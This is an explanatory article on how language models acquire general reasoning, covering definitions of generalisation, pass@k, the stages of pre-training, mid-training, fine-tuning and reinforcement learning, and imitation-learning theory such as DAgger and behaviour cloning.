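# How AI systems might acquire general reasoning: training regimes, curricula and imitation-based learning

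## What is general reasoning, and how are current models trained for it?

In AI research, reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on one another. It is general to the extent that it carries over to problems unlike those the system saw in training. The idea that a machine might learn this ability instead of being given hand-written rules goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Most current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Until about 2024, developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Since then, developers have also trained them to write out long chains of intermediate steps and rewarded them when the result is correct, and performance in mathematics and programming has risen steeply.

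The definition describes how a system reaches an answer and does not address whether it understands anything. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, uses nearly the same wording. It distinguishes explicit reasoning, which the model writes out, from implicit reasoning, which happens in the network's internal numerical activity, so only the answer can be read. In the notation of another survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model receives an input x, produces steps z₁ to z_M, and then gives an answer a.

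The steps a model writes may not be how it reached its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of letters with two operations: replacing each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet, and moving the letters one position round the string. When models trained on the operations in one order were tested on the opposite order, they wrote wrong steps every time but always gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

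### Four ways for reasoning to be general

It helps to have a version of the definition that lets us count steps. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) build each problem from a dependency graph. The nodes are quantities, the arrows show which quantity depends on which, and the number of arrows gives the number of arithmetic operations. A template then turns the graph into a story about a subject such as animals in a zoo. A solution counts as correct only if every step matches the graph and the final answer is right.

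Such a graph lets us define one kind of generality as solving problems that need more operations than any in training. Zhang and colleagues call this extrapolative generalisation. A model trained on problems of two to ten operations may fail on one with fifteen, even though no single operation in it is new. Longer problems are harder because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, finishes a ten-step chain correctly 82% of the time and a twenty-step chain 67% of the time.

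Reasoning can also carry over to new wording or a new setting, as when the zoo problem is rewritten to be about a school but keeps the same graph. Zhang and colleagues call this contextual generalisation. A model has it if its accuracy holds steady when only the wording or setting changes.

Transfer to other fields is harder, because the facts and the permitted steps change along with the vocabulary. Habits such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases could carry over from algebra to chemistry. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, doubts that today's models can transfer much in this way. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) observes that models do well in a field when their training covered its knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. It concludes that their reasoning is tied to domain knowledge in a way human reasoning is not.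 This contrast seems a little too sharp, since a chemist's reasoning also depends on knowing chemistry, but the two conditions usefully describe where models have succeeded.

The remaining kind concerns tasks whose rules the system has to discover. In the foundation's benchmark, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning and then plan. People can solve all of the environments, while the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%.

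A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A pocket calculator, for example, handles chains of any length but can do nothing else. Calling test problems "out-of-distribution", meaning that they differ from everything in the training data, is therefore not very informative unless we specify how they differ. Zhao and colleagues try to measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of problems. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They prove that the expected error on test problems is at most the training error, plus a term proportional to this distance, plus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. Because this is only an upper bound, a large distance allows failure but does not guarantee it. When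 the distance is close to 1, the bound is higher than the worst possible error, so the theorem cannot settle whether a model's reasoning will transfer.

### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a given range of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's priors (what was built in), its experience (what it has met so far) and the tasks' generalisation difficulty (how far they depart from that experience). If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less in the way of priors and experience.

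He argues against simply measuring skill because developers with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge can bring a system to any level on a given task. The score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle another task. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program whose makers prepared it for chess alone.

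Chollet also grades generalisation by how new the situation is. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as new photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain, including situations the developers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also notes, importantly for language models, that a problem can be new to the system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it.

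*ARC-AGI-3* applies the definition by counting actions. A system matches people if it needs no more actions than they do in an environment it has never seen. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, however long it runs, a choice the report itself describes as opinionated. Applying Chollet's idea to language models raises the further problem of how to count the trillions of words they were trained on. Those words are experience if the learner is the blank network, but a prior if the learner is the finished model facing a new task. The same model looks inefficient in the first case and may look efficient in the second.

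### Policies, attempts and pass@k

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the model can still adapt to material in the prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens. The policy also covers actions in an environment, because the model writes its commands as tokens.

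To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text generated before the answer. A rollout is a complete attempt at a problem, including both the trace and the answer. A verifier is a program or another model that checks whether the attempt is correct, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code.

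Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each attempt. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out for a single problem. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which OpenAI's early code model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula turns these into:

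| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

On their whole set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula's curve bends downwards as p increases. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, where n is more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections of k attempts that contain no correct one.

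Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions, and much of the argument about training depends on this. If a model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@100 is nearly 100%. Suppose training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises to 45% while pass@100 falls to 50%, because the model solves the first problem more reliably but can no longer solve the second. Neither number purely measures reasoning, though. With enough attempts, a model can guess a short numerical answer, and *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that every pass@1 score depends on a token limit, so a gain may only mean that the model now finishes within it.

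### From raw text to rewarded attempts

Developers usually train a reasoning model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous stage. The stages differ in what the model learns from and in how much information each example provides.

Pre-training is by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a very large body of text and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more likely. No one has to label the text, and every token yields a correction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pre-training as the stage that supplies most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language. The largest model in the family was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages,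 code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of its pre-training data by machine.

Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and what follows, usually with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions with worked answers. It is shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with a growing share of long documents and records of models using tools. The model that comes out of pre-training and mid-training, before any fine-tuning or reward-based training, is called the base model.

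In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to example problems, token by token. The model still gets feedback on every token, but only for one way of answering, and it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had written something else.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores instead of examples. It generates its own attempts, called rollouts, a verifier checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. When the check is automatic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward also scores the intermediate steps. The training is on-policy, meaning that the attempts come from the model being trained and so contain its own mistakes. With an outcome reward, a rollout of a hundred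 thousand tokens may receive only one score. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so Zhang and colleagues recommend problems at the model's edge of competence, which it usually fails but solves in some of many attempts.

The order of the training stages is a convention. For its largest model, the K2 team ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following. It then merged their weights and did supervised fine-tuning last.

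### A worked case: MiMo-V2.6-Pro

*MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), a report by the LLM-Core team at the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one full run of this sequence. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights, of which about 42 billion are used to process any one token. Pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens, 27 trillion of them text and the rest a mixture that included images, video and audio. Mid-training then centred on agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The data included whole code repositories and records of agents working on coding, research and visual tasks. The team also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to a million tokens. The stated aim was to widen the range of solutions the model could find later, during reinforcement learning. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning followed.

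In *MiMo-V2.6*, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems at every step of reinforcement learning. This produced about 25,000 rollouts per step, totaling between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, and the rest were visual design, general tool use, cybersecurity and following long contexts. For a cybersecurity task, the model had to construct an input that triggers a known bug, and a program accepted it only if the crash had the right type and occurred in the right place. Design tasks have no such test, so the system graded them by combining written criteria with comparisons between attempts. The whole stage cost $2.6 million, split almost evenly between generating attempts and updating the weights, with 12.7% going to grading. The paper includes a timeline of 30 steps, which at the stated rate would come to roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, less than half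 a percent of the number used in pre-training.

During this stage, the model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks across 91 open-source projects in five languages. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions. Hand-written programs check how the finished code behaves. In a last stage, MiMo was trained on the outputs or probabilities of specialised teacher models, a method called distillation, after which it scored 71.9.

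The 14-point gain is large, but it is weak evidence of transfer to other fields because it came in the field that supplied two thirds of the practice. There is better evidence of transfer to new harnesses, the software that passes an agent tools and results. Xiaomi tested on three harnesses that the training had not used, and the average success rate rose from about 50% to 66%. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scores 19.0 on DeepSWE, so most of the new model's improvement over it came before reinforcement learning started.

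### The dispute over what this teaches

Researchers disagree about whether this sequence teaches a model to reason or only reproduces, and then sharpens, what people have written down. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning traces imitate those in the training data and break down on problems unlike that data. *What Outcome RL Buys* cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that, when hundreds of attempts are allowed, base models solve more problems than their reward-trained versions, which solve almost nothing that the base models cannot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and substituted the reward-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reward training. The result fits the idea of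 sharpening, although knowing what to do at a few decisive points may be a good part of reasoning skill. On the other side, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on data they fully controlled. They found that reward training at the edge of the models' competence let them solve problems with longer chains of steps than any in pre-training, which the base model had failed even with 128 attempts. On the kinds of problems pre-training had already covered, the same method improved success on a single attempt (pass@1) but did not change success within 128 attempts (pass@128). They conclude that the two sides have been studying different problems. That is plausible, but their models had 100 million weights and did synthetic arithmetic, and it is very hard to establish what pre-training covered for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

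## What reasoning can a model learn by predicting text?

Reward training can only reinforce attempts that a model already makes, so a lot depends on what the model has learned from predicting text. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, …, x_T, pre-training lowers the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss on a token is 0 if the model assigned it a probability of 1, 0.69 if it assigned 0.5, and 4.6 if it assigned 0.01. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue each passage in a given way. Pre-training is therefore a form of imitation, in which the text so far is the situation and the writer's next token is the action to copy.

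Copying style lowers a model's loss a lot, but reasoning can lower it further. Suppose a web page shows a program that prints 17 × 23, followed by its output. A model that knows only that a three-digit number comes next gives the right number a probability of 1/900, for a loss of 6.8 nats. A model that can multiply has almost no loss there. Likewise, many sentences would suit the style of a proof's next line, but far fewer follow from the lines before. The incentive to calculate is weak, though. If such an output appears once in a million tokens, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by about 0.000007 nats per token.

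### Prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting text can take more ability than its writers had. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, but the model sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, the model has to anticipate experimental results that scientists only had to report. People also make mistakes without understanding them, and predicting which mistake someone will make takes a detailed model of how that person thinks.

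The argument shows that abilities beyond the writers' own would keep lowering the loss, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't factor large products. A model that can't factor a product spreads its probability over the plausible numbers, so its loss on them stays higher while it improves on other text. Commenters on the essay also objected that its title is about what the models are, while its argument concerns only the task they are trained on.

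A model can also lower its loss without reasoning. If it has memorised a proof, it can predict the next line without following the argument. Shortcuts can also come from the way training presents the text, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains with a small puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead. During training the model always sees the correct path so far, so it quickly learns to write whichever point comes next along it. The later steps then provide no signal about how to choose the first. The model memorises the first steps of the training puzzles and picks the first step at random on new ones. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that next-token training has the same problem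 with any text whose writer had to settle on a hidden plan first.

A model can predict well without understanding the underlying process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions well even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed across parts of the data. The model, like Kepler, didn't need Newton's theory to predict orbits, which makes this failure less damning. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds at one prediction task can handle another.

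### Why intermediate steps help

A model may also know all the relevant facts but fail to combine them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that writing out steps helps because each training document covers only a few closely related things. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions the climate of the capital. If a model asked about that climate first writes that the capital is Paris, it then only has to answer a question about Paris, which its training text covered.

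To see how this works with probabilities, suppose that weather reports record whether it rained (A) and whether the river was high (B), while harbour notices record the river level (B) and whether the ferry stayed in port (C). No document mentions both rain and the ferry. The river is high on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The ferry stays in port on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of other days. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then

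P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for a rainy day and 0.24 for a dry one. If it rains on half of all days, the ferry stays in port 48.5% of the time overall. A model that answers directly tends to give a number near that for both kinds of day, because it has never seen rain and the ferry together. A model that first writes down the state of the river can use the two relationships it has learned. Each written attempt picks only one state of the river, so getting close to 0.73 means averaging over several attempts.

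Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for chains like this, estimating through the intermediate variables is less biased than answering directly. Their proof assumes a learner that sees only neighbouring pairs and is pulled towards even odds. Even with imperfect learned links, each mixing 90% of the true probability with 10% even odds, the estimate for a rainy day is 0.68, while the direct answer is 0.5.

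They then trained small language models on networks of 100 variables. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships between those pairs much more accurately when they generated intermediate variables first, even though they chose the intermediate variables themselves. These steps made little difference when each sample showed nearly all the variables. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training data to do as well, even though its samples included the pairs withheld from the other models.

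Predicting text can teach a model to combine facts without writing out the steps, but this depends heavily on whether the text lets the model avoid combining them. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) fine-tuned language models on facts about 512 renamed people. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models were only about 1% accurate on grandparent facts left out of training. Accuracy rose to 73% when the sentences skipped the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Such a sentence comes close to stating the answer, but the same method still reached 50% in an artificial world without this hint, where ordinary prediction of the next state failed. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to get from "parent" to "child".

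### Which documents build reasoning?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to estimate how much removing a document from training would change the probability of a model's answer. For two models with 7 and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the maths problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The documents that influenced the maths answers more often showed a method, such as a short program that calculates the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem usually had a similar influence on others with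 different numbers.

This is good evidence that the models weren't just looking up answers. But a document's influence mostly did not carry over from one type of maths problem to another, so what the models had learned looks more like a collection of procedures than a general skill. The sample of 5 million documents was also small and could have missed rare documents containing the answers.

Code was unusually common among the influential documents, which fits a long-standing belief that it teaches reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues reported in 2025 that models did best overall when code made up about a quarter of their training text. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the benefit came from text that mixes code with explanation. The researchers removed only standalone programs from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and filled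 the gap with more of everything else. The model trained with the programs scored 14% lower on maths on average than the one trained without them, and 47% lower on olympiad problems. The two models scored about the same on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both saw the same number of tokens, so the differences in scores include the effect of losing the text that the programs displaced.

Maths text with a visible structure, such as subgoals, separate cases and checks, worked better. When such passages replaced some of the ordinary maths text, maths scores rose by 18% on average and programming scores fell by only about 1%. The selected passages were also long, so structure may not be the only cause. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) takes the idea further by training models on abstract artificial data before ordinary text.

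The effect of training on code also depends on the skill tested. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models whose training data was 45% code did worse on physical common sense than models whose data was 25% code, but better on some questions about social situations.

### Can fine-tuning make up for a lack of reasoning data?

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether it matters when a model first sees reasoning data. They trained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch, on a trillion tokens each. The baseline saw only a general corpus of web text, maths and code. For the other three, 20% of the training data consisted of questions with worked answers, drawn from one or both of two sets:

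- a curated set of 1.2 million examples from strong models, with reasoning traces averaging more than 10,000 tokens
- a diverse set of 336 billion tokens covering maths, code, science and general questions, with traces averaging about 550 tokens

They then fine-tuned all four models on the curated set and gave two of them reinforcement learning as well. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Stage | Baseline | Curated | Diverse | Both sets |
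|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 52.7 | 55.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 29.9 | 37.3 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | – | – | 56.7 |

The tests became harder after pre-training and changed again after fine-tuning, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Before fine-tuning, the diverse data raised the maths average from 47.2 to 75.6, but it raised the average on common sense and reading comprehension only from 75.6 to 76.5. The data therefore helped much more in the fields it covered than with reasoning in general.

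Even with twice as much fine-tuning, the baseline reached only 34.0, below the weakest of the models pre-trained on reasoning data. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully replace early exposure. This seems too strong, because the amounts of reasoning data were not equal. The other models had already been trained on about 200 billion tokens of it, and at 10,000 tokens per example, the doubled fine-tuning comes to only about half that.

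The advantage remained after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model pre-trained on both sets scored 45.2% and the baseline 12.3%. The paper describes the lead as growing at every stage, but its detailed results show that the lead on the same eight tests shrank in the last stage, from 20.8 points before reinforcement learning to 18.7 after it.

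Akter and colleagues also recommend diverse data for pre-training and high-quality data for fine-tuning. The evidence for high-quality fine-tuning data is strong. Models whose pre-training included reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the curated set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the diverse one. Doubling the diverse fine-tuning data lowered maths scores from 28.4 to 23.5. The evidence for diverse pre-training data is less clear. The curated set was so small that making it a fifth of the training data would have taken about 15 passes through it, so repetition may have lowered the scores of the model pre-trained on it.

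Repetition can do a lot of damage. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on different mixtures of maths web pages and worked solutions, and measured its loss on GSM8K solutions. The loss was 1.79 with no worked solutions, 1.61 when they made up 20% of the data, and 1.77 at 50%. With only worked solutions, which meant about 36 passes through the same set, it was 7.5. A share much smaller than 20% can still be useful. In the synthetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, about 1% exposure to a new setting was enough for later reward training to transfer to it.

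Huang and colleagues also ask how a model should divide its training between single facts and traces that chain them together. For a simplified network, they prove that the best weight on single facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

where L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in a trace. If q is 0.3, β is 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step chains. Longer reasoning thus calls for more practice on isolated facts, which is surprising at first. Their explanation is that long traces use up a lot of the training budget, leaving less for the facts that the traces don't cover.

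Delaying the worked solutions showed no benefit. Holding them back for the first 40% of training raised the loss slightly, from 1.74 to 1.77. Holding them back for the first 80% raised it to 2.41, but the model then trained only on worked solutions, so the harm may have come from that concentration rather than the delay.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, followed models through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used chess because it takes little computing power to study and is easy to check. A model's loss on human games after pre-training predicted well how it would do on puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a model with a billion weights trained on maths text, where versions with longer pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved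 faster during it. But more pre-training was not always the best use of computing power. As the total computing power for their smallest chess model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

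## What does a model learn by copying worked solutions?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training but applies it only to answers that developers have chosen as worth copying. Each example pairs a problem x with a response y, which consists of a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, give the loss on one example as

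L_SFT = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where π is the policy and the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The tokens of the problem don't count, so the model learns to answer problems and not to pose them. All response tokens count equally, which means that a trace of 10,000 tokens with a five-token answer gets almost all of its influence from the trace. Yu and colleagues write that long traces compel a model to learn how problems are really solved instead of relying on surface patterns. As in pre-training, though, a model can also lower the loss by memorising.

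Most traces now come from strong models and are checked by programs and other models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean AI company Upstage, describes this process for programming. The team collected proposed code changes from public projects in 18 languages and rebuilt the software around each one. They kept a task only if its tests failed on the old code and passed with the real fix, and they deleted the project's version history so that models couldn't look up the fix. Models then attempted the tasks, and filters removed attempts with malformed commands or low scores from a model judge. For terminal tasks, Upstage deliberately included traces in which the model hits an error and recovers.

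A good trace for one model can be a bad one for another. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models don't consistently benefit from long traces from strong models and do better with shorter traces from smaller teachers.

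### Why shown steps can make a hard problem learnable

The clearest case for copying steps comes from the toy problem of finding the parity of a string of bits, which is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. This is easy with a running total. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the total goes odd, odd, even, odd, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. In a harder version, only some of the bits count, and the learner isn't told which. It sees random strings of, say, 32 bits, each labelled odd or even according to the same 16 positions, and has to find those positions among about 601 million possible sets.

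A rule that uses 15 of the 16 correct positions agrees with the true label only half the time, as often as a coin flip would. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction of small weight changes that reduces the loss fastest, and here the gradient barely depends on which positions are correct. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a known result that the gradient's variance across the possible answers is at most F²/N, where F limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights and N is the number of possible answers. With N at 601 million, this variance is so small that a little noise hides the differences between answers.

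If every training string includes the intermediate results, the model can start by learning the first, which depends on only two bits, one of just 496 possible pairs. Once it can compute that result, the next is equally simple. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) arranged the steps as a tree instead of a running total, with parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. They proved that a simple network shown these steps learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the length of the string. Without the steps, the number grows exponentially. They also trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

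Wies and colleagues extend the proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided that the training data includes enough of the intermediate results. The result is limited because whoever writes out the steps must already know how to solve the problem, so the model learns a procedure that someone else has found. In the parity task, for example, the steps reveal which bits count.

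Kim and Suzuki also point out that the negative half of the result holds only if the errors in the gradient take a particularly unhelpful form, and that ordinary algebra solves the problem with about as many examples as there are bits. The difficulty therefore comes more from the learning method than from parity itself. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds that showing the steps gives a similar advantage when the answer depends on every bit. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a network with enough layers can learn in stages to carry out the steps internally, so a model may need to see them in training without having to write them out later.

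Kim and Suzuki's experiments show a weakness in this way of teaching. They trained small Transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, of which only 32 affected the answer. A model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A model that always received the correct earlier steps as input, as in supervised fine-tuning, solved the task. A third model was trained on the same steps as targets but had to build on its own earlier outputs. It got better at the steps, but its final answers never beat chance because its early mistakes made the later steps wrong. This kind of training worked only with a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were informative.

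### How small errors compound

In use, every model is in the position of that third one, because it has to continue from its own text. Even independent errors add up over a long solution. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. This estimate is still optimistic, because the 1% rate applies to the demonstrator's text, and after a mistake the text no longer looks like anything the demonstrator wrote. A model trained only on correct solutions has seen no examples of how to recover.

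In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and makes about half of them wrong on average, so for a small error rate ε per step, the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has 4.9 wrong steps on average and a task of 200 has 18.8, nearly four times as many. A learner that recovered immediately after each mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps on these tasks.

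Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell turned this into a general bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, π is the learner and π* the demonstrator. The error rate ε refers only to situations that the demonstrator gets into. For some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length, so a better proof can't remove the T² in general.

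Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects demonstrations where the learner actually goes:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The bound then becomes J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures errors in the learner's own situations and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to length. If one mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and DAgger has no advantage. Ross and colleagues used DAgger successfully in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The method requires an expert to be available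 throughout training.

### When copying works over long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain copying is better than its reputation. They study the logarithmic loss, which is the one used in supervised fine-tuning, and prove that with n demonstrations the learner's expected shortfall is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n

where R is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear.

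A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner keeps only candidate policies that match every demonstration from start to finish. If a candidate would deviate from the demonstrator at some step on a fraction p of problems, it matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, there is a 95% chance that every remaining candidate deviates on no more than about 0.1% of problems, whether a solution has ten steps or ten thousand. A longer demonstration checks more steps, so the error rate per step falls as solutions get longer, whereas the older bound treats that rate as fixed.

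The result depends on several conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates.
- The total reward must not grow with length, as when only the final answer counts. If every step earns its own reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to length.
- The learner must use the same weights at every step. With separate policies for each step, the dependence on length returns.
- The number of candidates must not itself grow with length.

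Language models meet the third condition, and mathematics problems with a checkable answer fit the second. The first is more doubtful, because a small model may be unable to represent what a large one does, and no model can copy a writer who used a book or a calculation that the trace leaves out. Human writers also vary. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable when demonstrators act partly at random and every step earns reward, unless there is some ability to recover. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

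They also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for advice during training cannot improve on copying. They accept that such advice probably helps in practice, and take this as a sign that the theory is still too coarse.

### Can an imitator beat its demonstrators?

A model that copies many demonstrators can be right more often than any one of them, though a perfect copy of a single demonstrator can't. If three experts answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). A model trained on all three learns to give each answer a probability equal to the share of experts who chose it. It is right 70% of the time if it draws its answers at random from those probabilities, but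 78.4% of the time if it always picks the most likely answer, which is the majority's choice.

Developers control this with the temperature, a setting τ that raises each probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling them all to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, an option that was twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely.

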